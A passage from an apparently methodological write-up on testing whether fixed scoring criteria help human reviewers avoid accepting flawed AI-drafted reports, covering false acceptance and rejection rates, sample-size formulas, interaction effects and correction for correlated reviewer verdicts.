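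The team should measure false acceptance and false rejection separately, so that it doesn't mistake harsher marking for better reviewing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise calls for tests of how well people work with AI to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Ghosh and colleagues measured both in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), where some of the AI's drafts contained planted errors and others had none.

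The team should also keep every item score, weight and override. If group B accepts as many flawed reports as group D, these records will help show why. Reviewers may have followed their rules but given the evidence inflated scores, or they may have scored it correctly and then overridden the result. The first problem needs clearer items, and the second needs stricter rules on overrides.

### How many reviews does the test need?

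The team first has to choose the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that is a fall in false acceptance from 40% to 25%. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of reviews in each group is then about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the two standards. With 0.40 and 0.25, the answer is about 150. A fall as large as the one among the students, from 65% to 41%, would take only about 64.

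These 150 reviews are all of flawed reports, because only a flawed report can be falsely accepted. Detecting a rise in false rejection from 10% to 20% would take about 200 more reviews in each group, all of sound reports. A smaller test could easily miss that rise and make the defence seem harmless.

Comparing two groups shows whether fixing criteria helps, but not whether it helps *against persuasion*. To test that, the team has to detect an interaction, meaning that fixing criteria helps more when reviewers read a persuasive explanation. Suppose false acceptance is 40% in group D and 25% in each of the others. Fixing criteria then lowers it by 15 points with the explanation and by nothing without it, so the interaction is 15 points. Because the team now has to allow for chance variation in four groups instead of two, it needs about 280 reviews of flawed reports in each group, nearly twice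 as many as before. If the interaction were half as large, it would need about four times as many.

The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent. A lenient reviewer will tend to accept every report they review, so each extra review from the same person adds less information. With *m* flawed reports per person and a correlation of *ρ* between that person's verdicts, the team should multiply the number of reviews by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For four reports each and a correlation of 0.2, this raises 150 reviews to 240, or 60 people per group. The team also needs plenty of different reports, since 240 reviews of one flawed report would show only how people react to that report.

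Few teams could do this with forty-page reports, but it is realistic with short ones, since 51 lawyers produced about 3,000 judgements for JudgmentBench in 242 hours. Several companies could also share a set of reports and pool their results.

A team with ten reviewers can still run a small version of the test to find out whether its instructions are clear and whether the flaws in its test reports are too easy to spot. It should not use the result to decide whether fixing criteria works. With 20 reviews of flawed reports in each group, a fall in wrong acceptances from 40% to 25% would be a fall from 8 to 5, and a difference of three could easily be luck.
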